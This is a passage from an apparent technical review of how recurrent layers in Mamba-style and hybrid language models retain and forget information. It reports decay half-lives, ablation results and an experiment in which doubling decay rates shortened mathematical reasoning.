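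On the stories, the best layer of the 2.8-billion-parameter model explained 22% of the variance in reading time. Surprisal from GPT-2, which measures how unexpected a word is to the model and is one of the strongest known predictors, explained 21%. In the 130-million-parameter model, the best layers were 16 and 17, which explained 14% and 18%. DeciMamba found that these same two layers had the longest reach.

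The timestep adds little to what other predictors explain. Word length, frequency, position and GPT-2 surprisal together explain about 53% of the variance, and adding the timestep from the best layer raises this to 54%. The increase is statistically significant for 8 of the 24 layers. On the eye-tracking data, the best layer of the smaller model explains only 4% of the variance in the time readers first spent on a word.

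In most layers, the timesteps are larger at the start of a sentence and at boundaries between major phrases, and smaller later in the sentence. A larger timestep discards more of the old state and writes more of the new word. These layers therefore tend to keep information within a sentence and discard it when the next one begins, so a token's influence depends on both its distance and the number of sentence boundaries that follow it. The alignment with human readers shows that networks and people respond to some of the same features of text, but not that they forget in the same way.

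### Recurrent memory in the hybrid models of 2026

*DASC* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimated how long the recurrent layers retain their state in three models that also contain attention layers. The paper calculated the decay per token from the trained weights, using a fixed typical value for the gate's input. The table shows the median decay over heads or channels, with the half-life and the number of tokens until 0.1% of the state remains.

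| Model | Median decay per token | Half-life (tokens) | Tokens until 0.1% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 0.969 | 22 | 219 |
| Kimi-Linear | 0.471 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.942 | 12 | 116 |

These figures are rough because real gates vary with the text and the erase term removes more. On sample texts, ranking units by this estimate agreed well with ranking them by observed decay (median rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.90), but these correlations compare only the order of the units, not the number of tokens. The medians also don't show the minority of units that retain information for much longer.

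Yu and colleagues then tested how much the recurrent state helps Qwen3-Next and Kimi-Linear find one fact in a long text. Erasing the stored attention entries cut accuracy from 100% to zero in both models, while erasing the recurrent state left it at 99% and 100%. Attention therefore does the exact recall in these models, though the recurrent state mattered more in harder tasks involving several keys, counting or reasoning.

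The effect of recurrent memories on the answer varies between models. *The Key Handoff* (2026) replaced these memories in all layers after the last attention layer of five Nemotron hybrids and measured how far the answer moved towards the value in the new memories. In Nemotron-H-8B, the score of that value rose by between 0.33 and 0.98 logits relative to competing answers, and an increase of 0.98 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The effects were smaller in two other models, between 0.13 and 0.41 logits. In Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 and Nemotron-H-47B, the replacement had no detectable effect.

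Recurrent layers can also recall facts without attention, though less well than with it. *M²RNN* (2026) compares models with 7 billion parameters on the RULER retrieval tasks, where Gated DeltaNet alone averaged 42.2 points and a hybrid with attention layers averaged 51.4.

A recurrent state is a matrix whose content often lies in only a few directions, and *SPARE* (2026) uses this to compress it. The number of directions, or rank, varies considerably between layers and heads. Rank describes one state at one moment, whereas effective state size describes how the past affects later outputs. A state can have a high rank and still have little effect on the output.

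In November 2026, Mia and Amini changed the decay in Qwen3.5 and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. Each recurrent head has a trained decay rate, which the model multiplies by an input-dependent timestep, as in Mamba. Doubling every rate squares every gate if the layer's inputs stay the same. A gate of 0.99, with a half-life of 69 tokens, becomes 0.98, with a half-life of 34. This changes only 288 numbers in the 2-billion-parameter model and requires no retraining.

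With their forgetting rates doubled, three models of 2 to 9 billion parameters wrote 12% to 23% less reasoning on one set of mathematics problems and 12% to 19% less on a second set that was not used to choose the factor of two. There was no detectable loss of accuracy. The smallest model's accuracy on the first set rose from 66.5% to 76.0%, mainly because more of its answers finished within the token limit. Slower forgetting lengthened the reasoning by up to 61% and lowered accuracy in 17 of 18 comparisons.

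Because Mia and Amini altered only the decay rates, their experiment shows that recurrent memory affects how these models reason, even though attention can still reach the whole text. It does not show which old information made the reasoning longer. Changing one layer alters the inputs to all later layers, and therefore their timesteps, so the half-lives in those layers may not have halved.
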